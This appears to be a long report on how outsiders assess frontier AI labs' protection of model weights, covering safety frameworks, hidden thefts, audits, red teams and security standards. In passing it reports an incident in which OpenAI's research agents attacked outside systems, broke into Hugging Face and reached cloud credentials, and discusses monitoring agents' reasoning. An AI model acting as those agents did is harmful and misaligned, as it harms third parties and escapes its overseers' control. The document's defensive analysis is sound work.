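Labs publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Most sentences about security in these documents are commitments, descriptions of controls or evidence that a control works. The text often mixes the three, so it helps to mark each in a different colour. Frameworks also change often, and the assessor should check which version is in force.

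The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework mostly states aims. It recommends defences roughly in line with RAND's SL2 for a model that could give significant help with a biological or chemical attack, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams. Using RAND's scale makes these aims easy to compare with a threat model. The SL2 aim leaves a gap, because SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders such as Ding, who worked at Google. The framework doesn't show which level Google has reached.

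The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists threat modelling, restricted access and regular outside audits among its security measures. A commitment to audits has some value, but an assessor needs the auditors' findings to tell whether the controls work.

Anthropic has published a fuller description. When it introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights and a preliminary limit on how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. The example lab has the same kind of limit, but Anthropic didn't disclose the speed, so outsiders can't work out whether a checkpoint would take minutes or days to leave. The standard then in force also didn't cover state programmes that specifically target the company. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this exclusion, which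 helps readers avoid giving the protections too much weight.

System cards, the reports that labs publish with new models, are more useful for rating attackers than for judging a lab's defences. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a committee of the US Congress that, according to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model completed every task in CyBench, a test of hacking skills. This result helps an assessor judge what somebody with the model could do, but not who can copy the model.

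### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI's technical report is a good document for trying out the three colours. Several sections are labelled "Changes made", but many of the sentences in them describe work still in progress, such as what OpenAI "is developing" or what "is being restricted". An assessor who copied the label would record unfinished work as finished.

OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment where the tests ran. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack. It moved the model's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

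By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped. On 29 July they shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been getting little traffic. If a company can overlook a running copy of the model it most wants to switch off, even during an emergency and with outside experts helping, an assessor mapping a lab's systems shouldn't expect a routine inventory to be complete.

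For other changes, OpenAI describes only the design. High-risk code must now run in isolated virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls around them. If monitoring flags something serious and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. This rule directly addresses the mistake of 27 June by making a pause the default. Whether tired staff will follow it at night, when a pause would delay an expensive run, depends on their habits, which a document can't show.

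OpenAI says its current system for monitoring the agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also reports that, in early experiments, giving the models the same instructions and software as the versions customers use cut their tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1 per cent of the baseline.

These results are encouraging, but OpenAI produced both, and the first comes from testing on an incident whose outcome was already known. OpenAI says it improved its monitor's ability to recognise the behaviour seen in the incident for its investigation. If the deployed system benefited from the same work, catching that behaviour is a much easier test than catching something new. The best evidence would come from outsiders trying a different kind of escape without telling the people on call.

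### Why silence proves little

Only some attacks get noticed, and victims disclose only some of those. The public record therefore probably underrepresents the most capable attackers, who are better at hiding and whose victims may have national security reasons to say nothing.

RAND's interviewees supported this, saying that most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. They could count only operations that somebody had detected, so their sample was also selective. Readers can't check their claim, but it would be surprising if it were wrong, given how long even exposed operations have lasted.

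In the SolarWinds operation, a group linked to Russian intelligence put a backdoor into a software company's updates. Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, describes the attack in Rodriguez's interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the attackers chose more than 200 of them for closer attention, including Microsoft and several US government departments. They had undetected access for an estimated 14 months. Outsiders still don't fully know what the attackers took, because governments classify such losses and companies try to play them down.

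If most thefts stay hidden, a year without a reported theft is only weak evidence that a lab's weights were not stolen. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves steal the weights of 100 out of 1,000 similar labs in a year, and that 80 of those thefts never become public. At the end of the year, 980 labs have no reported theft, but 80 of them have had their weights stolen. An assessor who began with a 10 per cent estimate of theft at a particular lab should therefore lower it only to about 8 per cent. If only 20 of the 100 thefts stayed hidden, the estimate would fall to about 2 per cent.

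A lack of known incidents is better evidence against some kinds of theft than others, because some are more likely to come to light. A criminal who wants a ransom has to contact the victim, and a leaker who posts the weights online makes the theft public. A state that wants to use a model quietly has a strong reason to keep the theft secret. If a lab has no known incidents, that is fairly good evidence that nobody has published its weights, but very little evidence that no foreign intelligence service has stolen them.

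Labs may know more about attacks than they publish. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, share information about threats and vulnerabilities through a private channel. This could help a lab learn from an attack on a competitor that was never made public, but not from attacks that no member has detected.

### Why alarm can mislead too

Some people gain from making an incident sound worse. Security companies sell protection, officials want support for their policies, and journalists want readers. Meserole warned Congress that cyber risks are "easy to sensationalize and overstate", before arguing that the threat is real. His organisation depends on AI companies for support, so he also has an interest in how Congress sees those companies.

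The Ding case shows that officials can overstate the evidence that a state was behind a theft. In the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a senior FBI official said that Ding had stolen the technology "on behalf of China's government". Seven months later the judge found too little evidence for that part of the case. An assessor who had classified the theft as a state operation in January would have had to reclassify Ding as an insider pursuing a business plan. The defences needed against him would be much the same, but the assessor would have overestimated how often states recruit engineers at AI labs.

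Companies can also dramatise their own failures. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and said other developers' models would soon be as capable. That prediction may be true, and AISI's results on open models suggest the same. But OpenAI's description makes the incident sound like an industry-wide problem, when part of the cause was a shared package service and a decision not to stop a test.

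The most common exaggeration is to treat a breach of one system as a breach of the whole lab. The headline "Hackers breached OpenAI" would fit both the 2023 forum breach and the 2025 Mixpanel breach, though the second intruder never entered OpenAI's own network. An assessor can avoid this by marking on the drawing which box the intruder reached and which boundaries remained between that box and the weights. The forum belongs in the office box, Mixpanel is a supplier at the edge, and Ding was an authorised user who took documents.

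The July incident is harder to place on the drawing. The agents controlled a research cluster and reached credentials for the service that stores OpenAI's cloud secrets. OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data or how its products worked, but that doesn't show how close the agents came to the weights. An assessor would need to know what those credentials could give access to before marking the remaining boundaries.

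## The private information an assessment needs

OpenAI can find out what the credentials its agents reached would give access to, but an outsider can't. An assessor who has drawn the example lab, listed the ways in and rated the attackers still lacks many facts like this one. The map so far could describe a dozen companies. To judge this lab in particular, the assessor needs answers to about fourteen questions, nine about the lab and five about the attacker.

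### Questions about the lab

*FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing attacks on machine-learning systems, offers a useful way to build such a list by tying each question about a system to something that makes an attack easier or harder. One question, for example, is how easily an attacker could corrupt the labels on training data. But judging that is the assessor's job, and people tend to be generous about their own systems, so it is better to ask the lab's staff how many people can edit the labels and when somebody last checked a sample.

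| Question | Who holds the answer | Which estimate it changes | Why they withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is every copy of the weights, including backups? | Storage and research teams, site operator | The number of attack paths | It would direct a thief to the weakest copy |
| How many people, services and AI agents can read or alter each copy? | Administrators of the login system | The chance that a stolen login or a bribe works | It shows recruiters whom to approach |
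| What limit on outgoing data does each exit actually enforce? | Network team, site operator | The time needed to copy a checkpoint | It shows a thief which exit to use |
| How long do security updates take, including firmware? | IT staff, hardware suppliers | The chance that a known flaw still works | It shows which flaws are still open |
| Which systems keep logs, and how soon does someone act on an alert? | Security team | The chance that an attack finishes before anyone stops it | It shows where nobody is looking |
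| What did the last red team (testers acting as attackers) reach, and what was off limits? | Head of security, testing firm | The chance that a whole path works | The report could serve as instructions |
| Which suppliers can log in, send updates or touch the machines? | Purchasing team, suppliers | The chance of an attack through a supplier | Contracts forbid it |
| How does the lab vet staff, contractors and technicians? | Personnel department, site operator | The chance that an insider helps | Privacy law, and it would help someone plant a candidate |
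| Which exceptions to the rules are in force, and when do they end? | Security and legal teams, whoever asked for them | Potentially every estimate above | It is a list of weak points, and embarrassing |

An assessor learns something even when a lab can't answer. RAND's SL2 includes monitoring copies of the weights across the company's network, so if the example lab can't list its copies, it probably hasn't reached SL2. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, similarly argues that a company that can't account for how it uses its chips may not fully understand its own activities, or may be trying to mislead the inspectors.

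An average can hide the worst cases. If the example lab says it installs urgent updates in six days on average, that could mean two days for each of 1,500 laptops and a year for each of 17 forgotten management controllers, the small computers that can take over a server. An attacker would choose the controllers, so the assessor should also ask for the slowest times.

Installing updates promptly also helps only if someone is looking for flaws, so a lab could install every available update and still run software that nobody has examined closely. Nevo says in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that AI chip firmware usually isn't audited, unlike much other firmware. He adds that the documentation for some widely used machine-learning software warns against using it where security matters.

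The question about exceptions is the easiest to leave out. For instance, the network team may have lifted the limit on one exit in March to move some data and never restored it. Everyone else at the lab would still say, in good faith, that the limit applies to every exit.

### Questions about the attacker

| Question | Who might hold the answer | Which estimate it changes | Why they withhold it |
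|---|---|---|---|
| Which zero-days does the attacker have for products the lab uses? | The attacker, sometimes an intelligence agency | The chance of breaking into fully updated software | An agency could reveal its source, or a flaw it uses itself |
| Is the attacker already inside the lab or a supplier? | The attacker, agencies, security companies | How many steps remain | A warning might alert the intruder |
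| Has it recruited anyone with access? | The attacker, a counterintelligence service | The chance of every path that needs an insider | It could endanger an informant or smear an innocent employee |
| How high a priority is this lab? | The attacker's leaders, agencies | The attacker's level and the number of attempts | It could reveal whose messages an agency reads |
| How much does the attacker mind getting caught? | The attacker's leaders, with analysts making guesses | Which methods it is willing to use | The guess may rest on secret sources |

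Outsiders can learn a little about each of these. On zero-days, Nevo says Chinese rules require any researcher or organisation with a presence in China to report the software flaws they find to the government, and severely punish sharing them with almost anyone else. He says the government passes the flaws to its hacking units. He infers that China has "dozens or hundreds" of zero-days, but says he doesn't know the number. A capable attacker could also get a steady supply by breaking into the channels that researchers use to report flaws to software companies. This is good reason to assume that a top state has zero-days, but it doesn't show whether any of them work on the example lab's machines.

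A target's priority matters because even rich states have to choose whom to attack. RAND cites a newspaper report, based on leaked documents, that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. The number is old and depends on what the agencies counted, but it is far smaller than the number of organisations worth attacking. Nevo says that in the SolarWinds operation, people manually controlled the attack on each of the roughly 200 chosen organisations, so someone had decided that each was worth the time.

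An attacker's tolerance for being caught can change faster than anything else in either table. If two countries go to war, the threat of sanctions or retaliation may no longer restrain either of them, even if neither has acquired new tools.

### Why the two sides have to be joined

Suppose the example lab takes 14 days to install an urgent update. Whether that is fast enough depends on the attacker. A criminal group that needs a month to start using a newly announced flaw will be too late, but one that needs two days will have 12 days to get in. Installing updates faster doesn't help against a state with a zero-day, because no update exists yet. An assessment therefore needs both the lab's update time, which the lab knows, and the attackers' speed, which an intelligence agency may know.

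*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) shows how much a lab can assess using only its own private information. It uses evidence about a lab's controls to determine whether an attack technique is feasible, assuming that an attacker in the right position, such as a supplier or an insider with access to data, can keep trying. It does not estimate what attackers want or how often they attack, and it warns against treating feasibility as likelihood. For example, a lab could use such a method to find that a corrupt supplier could replace its software, but it would still not know whether any supplier is corrupt.

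Information about attackers is just as incomplete on its own. An agency might learn that a foreign service can break into a certain model of network switch. If the agency doesn't know which switches the example lab uses, it can't tell whether the lab is in danger or whom to warn.

No single party normally knows both the lab's systems and the attacker's capabilities. Even the information about the lab is scattered, since the site operator knows who repairs the leased machines and the suppliers know who writes their updates. The main exception is an attacker that has already broken in, because it knows its own tools and has seen the lab's defences. A red team is in a similar position, so its results are unusually valuable. They show what people with known skills, tools and time could do against the real controls, but not what a stronger team would have done.

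Banerjee and Aarne propose a US centre where government agencies and AI companies could share what they know. Agencies would contribute profiles of attackers, warnings of ongoing operations and knowledge of zero-days that affect AI companies' systems. The companies would contribute incident reports, details of new kinds of attack and early signs of a campaign. Banerjee and Aarne say the Frontier Model Forum's existing exchange has no government members, so it can pool what several labs know but still lacks most of the information about attackers.

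### How an answer reorders the attack paths

Before getting any private answers, the example lab's assessor ranks four attack paths from most to least worrying. The table shows how each of three answers would change that ranking if it were the only one the assessor received.

| Attack path | Starting order | One exit has no limit | Every drive is encrypted | A state is already inside the site operator |
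|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technician carries out a drive | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| A thief uses a stolen login and copies a checkpoint over the network | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A bribed researcher copies a checkpoint | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| A state takes over the leased servers through their management controllers | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The assessor should ask about the unlimited exit together with the time the lab takes to stop a suspicious transfer, because that time affects how much the missing limit matters. Suppose the lab takes three days. At the documented limit of 10 megabits a second, a thief would have about a sixth of a checkpoint by then. Through a forgotten exit that runs at 1 gigabit a second, the thief would have all of it within four and a half hours. If the lab took a month, the thief would get the whole checkpoint either way, and the missing limit would matter much less.

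Encryption moves the technician from first place to last, provided the lab keeps the keys out of his reach. The news about the site operator puts the state, previously last, in first place because the state has already done the hardest part of its attack. Nothing at the lab has changed, and an inspector who spent a month checking the lab's own cluster might have found no sign of the state's progress.

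### Which questions to ask first

A question is worth asking if some plausible answer would change what the lab does. Decision theorists call the benefit of having the answer the value of information, and a small example with invented numbers shows how to estimate it.

Suppose the lab can afford one project this quarter, and each project would completely close one path:

- **Drive controls.** A technician has a 20 per cent chance of stealing a checkpoint if the drives are unencrypted and none if they are encrypted. The assessor thinks the two are equally likely, so the average is 10 per cent.
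- **New network exits.** A thief has a 2 per cent chance if the limit covers every exit and a 30 per cent chance if it doesn't. The assessor is 80 per cent sure that it does, which gives an average of 7.6 per cent.
- **A separate management network.** A state has a 1 per cent chance if it has few suitable zero-days and a 6 per cent chance if it has many.

With no further information, the lab should choose the drive controls, which remove 10 percentage points of risk on average. Suppose it first checks whether the limit covers all the network exits. There is an 80% chance that it does, in which case the lab still chooses the drive controls. Otherwise, the lab finds a gap and builds new exits instead, removing 30 points. The average reduction is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 points, which is 4 points more than without the check.

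| What the lab asks before choosing | Average risk removed | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 points | None |
| Does the limit cover every exit? | 14 points | 4 points |
| Are the drives encrypted? | 13.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Both of these | 14.8 points | 4.8 points |
| How many zero-days does the state have? | 10 points | None |

Answering the zero-day question has no value here because it would not change what the lab does. The answer could raise the estimate for the state's path sixfold, to 6 per cent, but that path would still be less urgent than the drives. People often rank questions by how alarming the answer might be, which would put this one at the top.

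The two useful questions also overlap. Each is worth about 4 points alone, but once the lab has checked the exits, asking about the drives adds only 0.8 points, so an assessor should rank the remaining questions again after each answer. The ranking should also account for the effort needed to get an answer. An engineer might test the exits in an afternoon, while an agency could take months to answer a question about zero-days or refuse to answer.

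How much a piece of private information matters depends on the decision. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs that may eventually need the strictest protection to start planning secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks now, since these can take years. Whether a top state has made the lab a priority matters a great deal for that decision. It matters less for careless talk and weak internal procedures. Their experts thought attackers at every level could exploit such weaknesses, so the lab should fix them without waiting to find out who is attacking.

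When the numbers are too uncertain for a calculation like this, the assessor can write down the best and worst plausible answers to each question and what the lab would do in each case. If the lab would do the same thing in both cases, the assessor can leave that question for later.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Attackers could use most of the answers in the lab's table. RAND treats secrecy itself as a security measure, and at SL4 a lab must designate as sensitive the details of how it protects its weights. Banerjee and Aarne make the same argument about the filters that remove poisoned training data. They would also classify the results of government red-team exercises and share only anonymised lessons with other companies.

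Agencies have to protect their sources as well. Suppose a counterintelligence service tells the example lab that a foreign state has recruited one of the technicians. If the technician loses his job the next morning, the people who recruited him will ask who knew, and an informant may be in danger. The service might therefore tell the lab only to review access to its drives, which is safer for the informant but much less useful to the lab.

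Companies also worry about liability. A written list of known, unrepaired weaknesses helps a security team decide what to fix, but after a theft it would help anyone suing the company. Sharing the list with competitors could raise antitrust problems. Banerjee and Aarne say existing US legal protections for sharing security information don't necessarily cover attacks such as data poisoning, and they want the government to explicitly protect sharing information about them.

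But a careless lab can give the same reasons for silence as a careful one. Brundage and colleagues describe a conflict of interest inside AI companies, which decide whether their own products are safe enough while trying to release them quickly. They say public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. RAND warns that one security team's peculiar view of the threats could have consequences far beyond its company. Secrecy can also weaken the defence. Banerjee and Aarne concede that dividing knowledge of the filters among separate teams might produce worse filters and would concentrate power in the few people who understand the whole system.

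Cryptographers have long had a version of this argument. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. A key is much easier to change after a leak than a design is. By that standard, the example lab should keep its passwords and alarm locations secret, but it shouldn't rely on the unlimited exit staying undiscovered.

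Secrecy also works better against some attackers than others. A hobbyist probably won't find a weakness unless somebody publishes it. A state that is already inside the network can find it without help, so secrecy then mainly keeps it from people who might insist that the lab fix it. Secrecy is therefore most justified for weaknesses the lab is about to fix, and less justified the longer they stay open.

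Much of the dispute is about how much detail to release. The example lab could publish the date when outsiders last tested its exits, the share of its systems that keep logs and the number of exceptions more than 90 days old, without identifying the exits, systems or exceptions. Attackers would learn a little from these figures, but customers and governments would learn much more, because they could see whether the lab was improving. Fear of lawsuits is the weakest reason for secrecy, since avoiding them protects the company rather than the weights. Legal protection for honest records would address that fear without hiding the weaknesses from everyone.

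### What an outsider can still conclude

Because so much has to stay private, outsiders can't reliably rank the four attack paths or establish that no theft has happened, but they can still draw several other conclusions.

Outsiders can reject claims that are too strong. In 2024 RAND thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice alone could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. So a lab claims too much if it sells access to its model online, describes only ordinary protections and says its weights are safe from every attacker, unless it can show what has changed since. Outsiders can also reject exaggerated alarm. The claim that "any hacker could download the model tonight" is true only if the hacker has a working login and a fast way to copy the weights out, and the security team doesn't react. Anyone who makes it should have evidence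 for all three.

Outsiders can also set bounds using public facts and arithmetic. Suppose the example lab announces that it sends customers 10,000 answers a second. If each is 5 kilobytes, the site's connections must carry at least 400 megabits a second. At that speed, an attacker could send out a 2-terabyte checkpoint in about 11 hours. If the lab also says that a limit on all the site's outgoing data would make theft take weeks, the two statements can't both be true. The limit must apply to something narrower, such as the storage zone, and an outsider can ask the lab what it covers.

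An outsider who can't check a fact can still state a conclusion that depends on it. Brundage and colleagues add that findings should expire when their assumptions stop being true. An assessor could write that a conclusion about the example lab holds only until the lab leases a third site or changes the company that runs the second. Readers would then know when to stop relying on the conclusion, without needing secret information.

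Finally, outsiders can compare a lab's published design with a benchmark, such as RAND's levels or, for the most demanding cases, the newer *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). The standard's main example is a lab that is close to fully automating its own AI research and faces an OC5 operation. It covers integrity and availability as well as theft, and it applies to research, software and the model's inputs and outputs along with the weights. A design that protects only the weights would not meet the standard, but this is not a fault in a lab that has never claimed to stop such an attacker.

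An outsider can use these comparisons to count the missing measures but not to judge how much each one matters, because RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which ones contribute most to security. Testing the public product doesn't help much either. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its customer-facing service well while leaving its training systems and stored weights comparatively exposed.

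A public document is also better evidence that a lab falls short of a security level than that it meets one. If the example lab's published design lets a single administrator copy a checkpoint, an outsider can be fairly confident that the lab is below SL3, which requires a second person's approval. If the design requires two people, the outsider still can't tell whether the second person reads requests before approving them.

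## How outside assessors can obtain and check private information

An assessor with access to the example lab could find out whether the second person reads requests before approving them. The login system records when each request arrived and when someone approved it. If most approvals took four seconds, the second person was not reading most of the requests. The lab would probably never publish that record, but might show it to an outsider who had signed a confidentiality agreement.

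Outsiders have six main ways to obtain or check this kind of information.

| Channel | What it can reveal | Who usually pays | Who reads the full result | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential audit | Settings, records, contracts, what staff say | The lab | The lab's leaders, perhaps a regulator | The lab keeps the awkward parts out of scope |
| Commissioned red team | Whether skilled attackers can complete an attack path | The lab | The head of security | The rules exclude the easiest routes |
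| Government-led red team | The same, with an intelligence agency's methods | The government | People with security clearance | The people who have to fix the problem can't read the report |
| Cleared staff receiving threat intelligence | Who is attacking, and how | The government and the lab | A few employees | Warnings arrive late or are too vague to use |
| Sharing centre for the industry | Attacks on other labs and on suppliers | Members, the government or both | Members | Members hold back, or never noticed the attack |
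| Evaluators placed inside the lab | How people behave from day to day | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | They come to depend on their host |

An auditor paid by a lab has a reason to be lenient if they hope for another contract next year. Such audits can still be useful, since companies pay their financial auditors too, but the assessor should ask who can dismiss the auditor and whether anyone outside the lab sees the full report.

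### Audits and commissioned red teams

Auditors often check a sample, which works badly when an attacker needs only one mistake. Suppose an auditor picks 20 of the 200 accounts that can read the example lab's weights. If ten of the 200 have permissions they shouldn't, the sample has about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten. If only one does, the chance of missing it is nine in ten. The auditor should have software check all 200 accounts and save sampling for work that needs a person, such as reading approval requests.

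Auditors can also run small experiments. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing the filters on training data by planting samples they should catch. Auditors could test the limit on outgoing data in a similar way, by sending a harmless 10-gigabyte file through every exit. At 10 megabits a second the transfer would take more than two hours, but through an exit with no limit it could take 80 seconds. This test covers only the exits the lab knows about, so someone also has to look for others.

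Some codebases are too big to inspect this way. IFP, an American think tank, says leading labs can have up to billions of lines of code. It wants the National Security Agency (NSA) and other US agencies to develop their techniques for auditing software and pass them on to labs.

A red team tries to complete a whole attack path. If it gets out with a checkpoint, it has shown that the path works, which paperwork alone could not do. A failed attempt proves less, partly because the team works under restrictions. Commissioned testers generally can't bribe or threaten anyone, and a lab can't always authorize them to attack equipment that someone else owns. At the example lab, those two restrictions could prevent the team from testing an attack through the technician at the leased site, who was the assessor's top concern.

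### Government-led red teams

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to pay for regular attacks on frontier labs by expert teams. They cite Eligible Receiver 97 as a precedent. In that classified 1997 exercise, an NSA team simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure, using only public tools and off-the-shelf equipment, and showed that the defences were inadequate. The findings led to what eventually became US Cyber Command. The exercise is good evidence that a state's own testers can find serious weaknesses and get leaders to act. But a company first has to agree to let the testers in, which wasn't an issue when the military was testing itself.

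Their programme would divide the work, because people who can break into networks usually don't know how to corrupt a model, and those who do may lack a spy agency's skills. Intelligence agency teams would try to get into the data stores, clusters and development systems. Private security firms would assume that somebody had already got in, and would try to sabotage or subvert a model. In the first round they would have full access and know all the defences. Each later round would remove some of these advantages, until the defenders could detect and block the attack.

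The private firms would attack a replica, since an attack on a real training run could ruin it and waste millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne aren't confident that a replica would be realistic enough. They are right to worry, because a replica built from the example lab's official settings would leave out the temporary permission to edit training data that somebody forgot to cancel. They are also unsure how to test the poisoning of pre-training data. Later training might remove the planted behaviour, and if it didn't, the lab might have to start the run again.

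One or two labs would volunteer in the first year, and two or three more in the second. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for labs that hold large federal contracts or count as critical infrastructure. Readers would need to treat results from the first two years with some caution, because the labs that volunteer may be the ones most confident of passing.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how to get labs to adopt better security, also suggests that the NSA and CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, could test labs' defences. In some of these exercises, attackers and defenders would work together, which teaches the defenders more but is a poorer test of whether they would notice a real intruder.

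### What intelligence agencies could pass on

Audits and red teams don't reveal who is currently attacking the lab. A government agency may know, but it will normally tell only people it has vetted, so the lab needs a few employees with security clearances.

A cleared employee can still find the information hard to use. Suppose an agency warns the example lab's head of security that a foreign intelligence service can break into one model of network switch. She can order her engineers to replace the switches but can't tell them why, so they may give the job low priority. Some people Mitch and colleagues interviewed complained that companies can't always act on what the government tells them. Mitch and colleagues recommend a single federal contact for labs, simpler channels for classified warnings and more intelligence gathering on threats to labs.

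They also suggest that the government could help vet labs' employees, as it already does for transport workers. This would give an assessor better evidence about insiders than a lab's own background checks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes requiring companies to tell the government how they protect their weights and training, and expects them to need the security agencies' help at SL4 and SL5.

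A sharing centre would spread such warnings more widely. Banerjee and Aarne propose one, modelled partly on the financial industry's, that would include the main American labs, the companies that run their data centres, and agencies such as the NSA and FBI. The White House's AI Action Plan already calls for a similar centre, but Banerjee and Aarne say it would serve critical industries that use AI and leave out the companies that build AI.

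Meserole, by contrast, told Congress that improving existing channels would be faster and more effective than setting up new institutions. The Frontier Model Forum, which he runs, operates one such channel for its six member companies, and many labs also have voluntary links with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He has an obvious interest in favouring existing channels, though he may be right that improving them would be faster. With either approach, somebody has to settle what companies can share under antitrust and export-control law, and whether anything they give an agency could later become public.

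An outside assessor probably won't belong to any of these channels, but can still ask the lab which warnings it received in the past year and what it did about each one. If the lab received thirty warnings and has no record of acting on any of them, its membership adds little to its security.

### Evaluators who stay

An evaluator who works inside a lab for months can see habits that a visitor would miss, such as whether tired staff pause a training run when an alert comes in at night. Investigators can also learn a lot from a short stay, as they did in six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI had limited their investigation to one week of events, and a longer stay wouldn't have changed that.

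The evaluators' rights therefore matter more than where they work. They should be able to choose what to look at, record every refusal and publish their conclusions without the lab's approval, apart from a check for details that would help an attacker. Rotating evaluators also helps, because people who work alongside the security team every day may become reluctant to embarrass it, and some may hope for a job at the lab.

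An assessor can ask an embedded evaluator what the lab last refused to show them. If the answer is "nothing", the lab may be unusually open, or the evaluator may be asking for too little. The assessor should also add the evaluators to the map of the attack surface, because anyone who can read the weights is an insider.

### What happened in other industries

Other companies have also held dangerous or sensitive things and preferred to judge their own security. Mitch and colleagues studied US security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records, the electricity grid, payment cards and government contractors. They identified four elements that a system of security rules needs and found that companies complied less where one of the four was weak.

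| Element | What went wrong elsewhere | What to ask about an AI lab's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | Staff investigating breaches of health-data rules fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023 | Are there enough skilled assessors, and can they insist on answers? |
| Security requirements | Cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites went more than a decade without an update | Do the requirements reflect what attackers can do now? |
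| Compliance verification | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so businesses handling card payments got certificates despite serious weaknesses | Has anyone tested the test? |
| Enforcement | Some electricity companies didn't fully follow voluntary standards, and Congress authorised penalties in 2005 | What happens if the lab fails? |

The study's clearest lesson is that self-assessments can miss basic security failures. The US health department at first relied mainly on them. When it began auditing a sample of organisations, it found widespread failures, including many organisations that lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department also let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found that some didn't use multifactor authentication, which RAND expects even at SL1. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win work.

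The health department's audits also failed. In 2024 its inspector general found them too narrow to judge how well organisations protected electronic records. A shortage of investigators was part of the wider problem. The rules cover more than a million organisations, and at one point the department had 60 investigators, or about one for every 16,000. Such a shortage should be easier to avoid with frontier labs, because there are so few that a small team could visit every one.

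The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stronger powers. Nuclear plants must report certain events and performance measures to it, and it sends inspectors to plants with repeated or serious problems. It can also revoke a plant's licence, which the plant needs to operate. An auditor who depends on a lab's goodwill has no comparable leverage. In most of the industries, though, regulators seldom used their harshest penalties and usually gave companies time to correct the problem.

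The chemical rules instead set 18 goals and let each site decide how to meet them. This makes sense for a university building that stores dangerous chemicals, where good locks would help more than a fence around the whole campus. But someone then has to judge whether each site's plan is good enough, which takes time and expertise.

The example lab's data limit shows the same trade-off. A cap of 10 megabits a second is easy to check, while a requirement that copying the model take at least two weeks is harder to check but closer to what the lab wants. A full 2-terabyte checkpoint takes 18.5 days to copy at that speed, but a compressed version half the size takes just over nine, so the lab could stay under the cap and still fail the two-week requirement.

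Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to say which of these systems made companies most secure, and few of their interviewees worked at AI labs at the time. Their study is therefore better evidence of how checks fail than of which checks keep attackers out.

### What a standard adds

A standard gives assessors a fixed list to check against. Without one, two auditors could both call a lab "secure" and mean different things, and the lab could pick whichever list suited it. Mitch and colleagues found that labs draw on a patchwork of general standards and guidance. They also compared the 126 measures in RAND's SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of controls. Several of RAND's measures had no detailed equivalent in those sets, including the requirement that testers periodically try to steal the weights.

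IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that drew on 21 experts, recommends building an AI data centre standard in phases, beginning with current best practice. Work has started on standards for two of RAND's levels, SL5 and SL3.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft updated on 4 June, has 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. It comes from a task force that includes security staff from frontier labs. The task force aims to enable American labs to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

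The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an overlay, a list of additions and changes to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing because a lab has to plan these years ahead. It also states that SL5 requires many other controls, so a lab that met all 43 in the draft would not have shown that it had reached SL5.

The draft is so demanding that the example lab could no longer send whole checkpoints quickly over the fibre line between its two sites. The weights would sit in an enclave inside a single building, on a network with no outside connections, and equipment at the edge of the enclave would physically limit how fast data could leave. Anything too big for that limit would have to travel on an encrypted drive. A thief would lose the fast route too, but the lab would then have to protect the drive, its key and the person carrying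 it.

The task force doesn't know the answers to some of the hardest questions, including whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help and whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data planted by a skilled attacker. Today's chips also lack adequate security. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some protections depend on the server's main processor, which an intruder might control.

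For most labs, a standard for SL3 would be useful sooner, because it would deal with insiders and criminal groups. According to NIST's agenda (2026), RAND presented one at a workshop in July 2026, and a speaker from CAISI presented a framework for an AI data centre security standard. NIST's draft analysis of data centre security is a separate document. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says that government contracts might refer to the final version. Until these texts are final, an assessor can take questions from them, but a claim to comply with a draft means little unless the version is specified.

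Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary standards for SL3 first, then SL4, then SL5 once the technology is ready. They want each standard to cover both theft and tampering, so that labs don't have to follow two competing lists.

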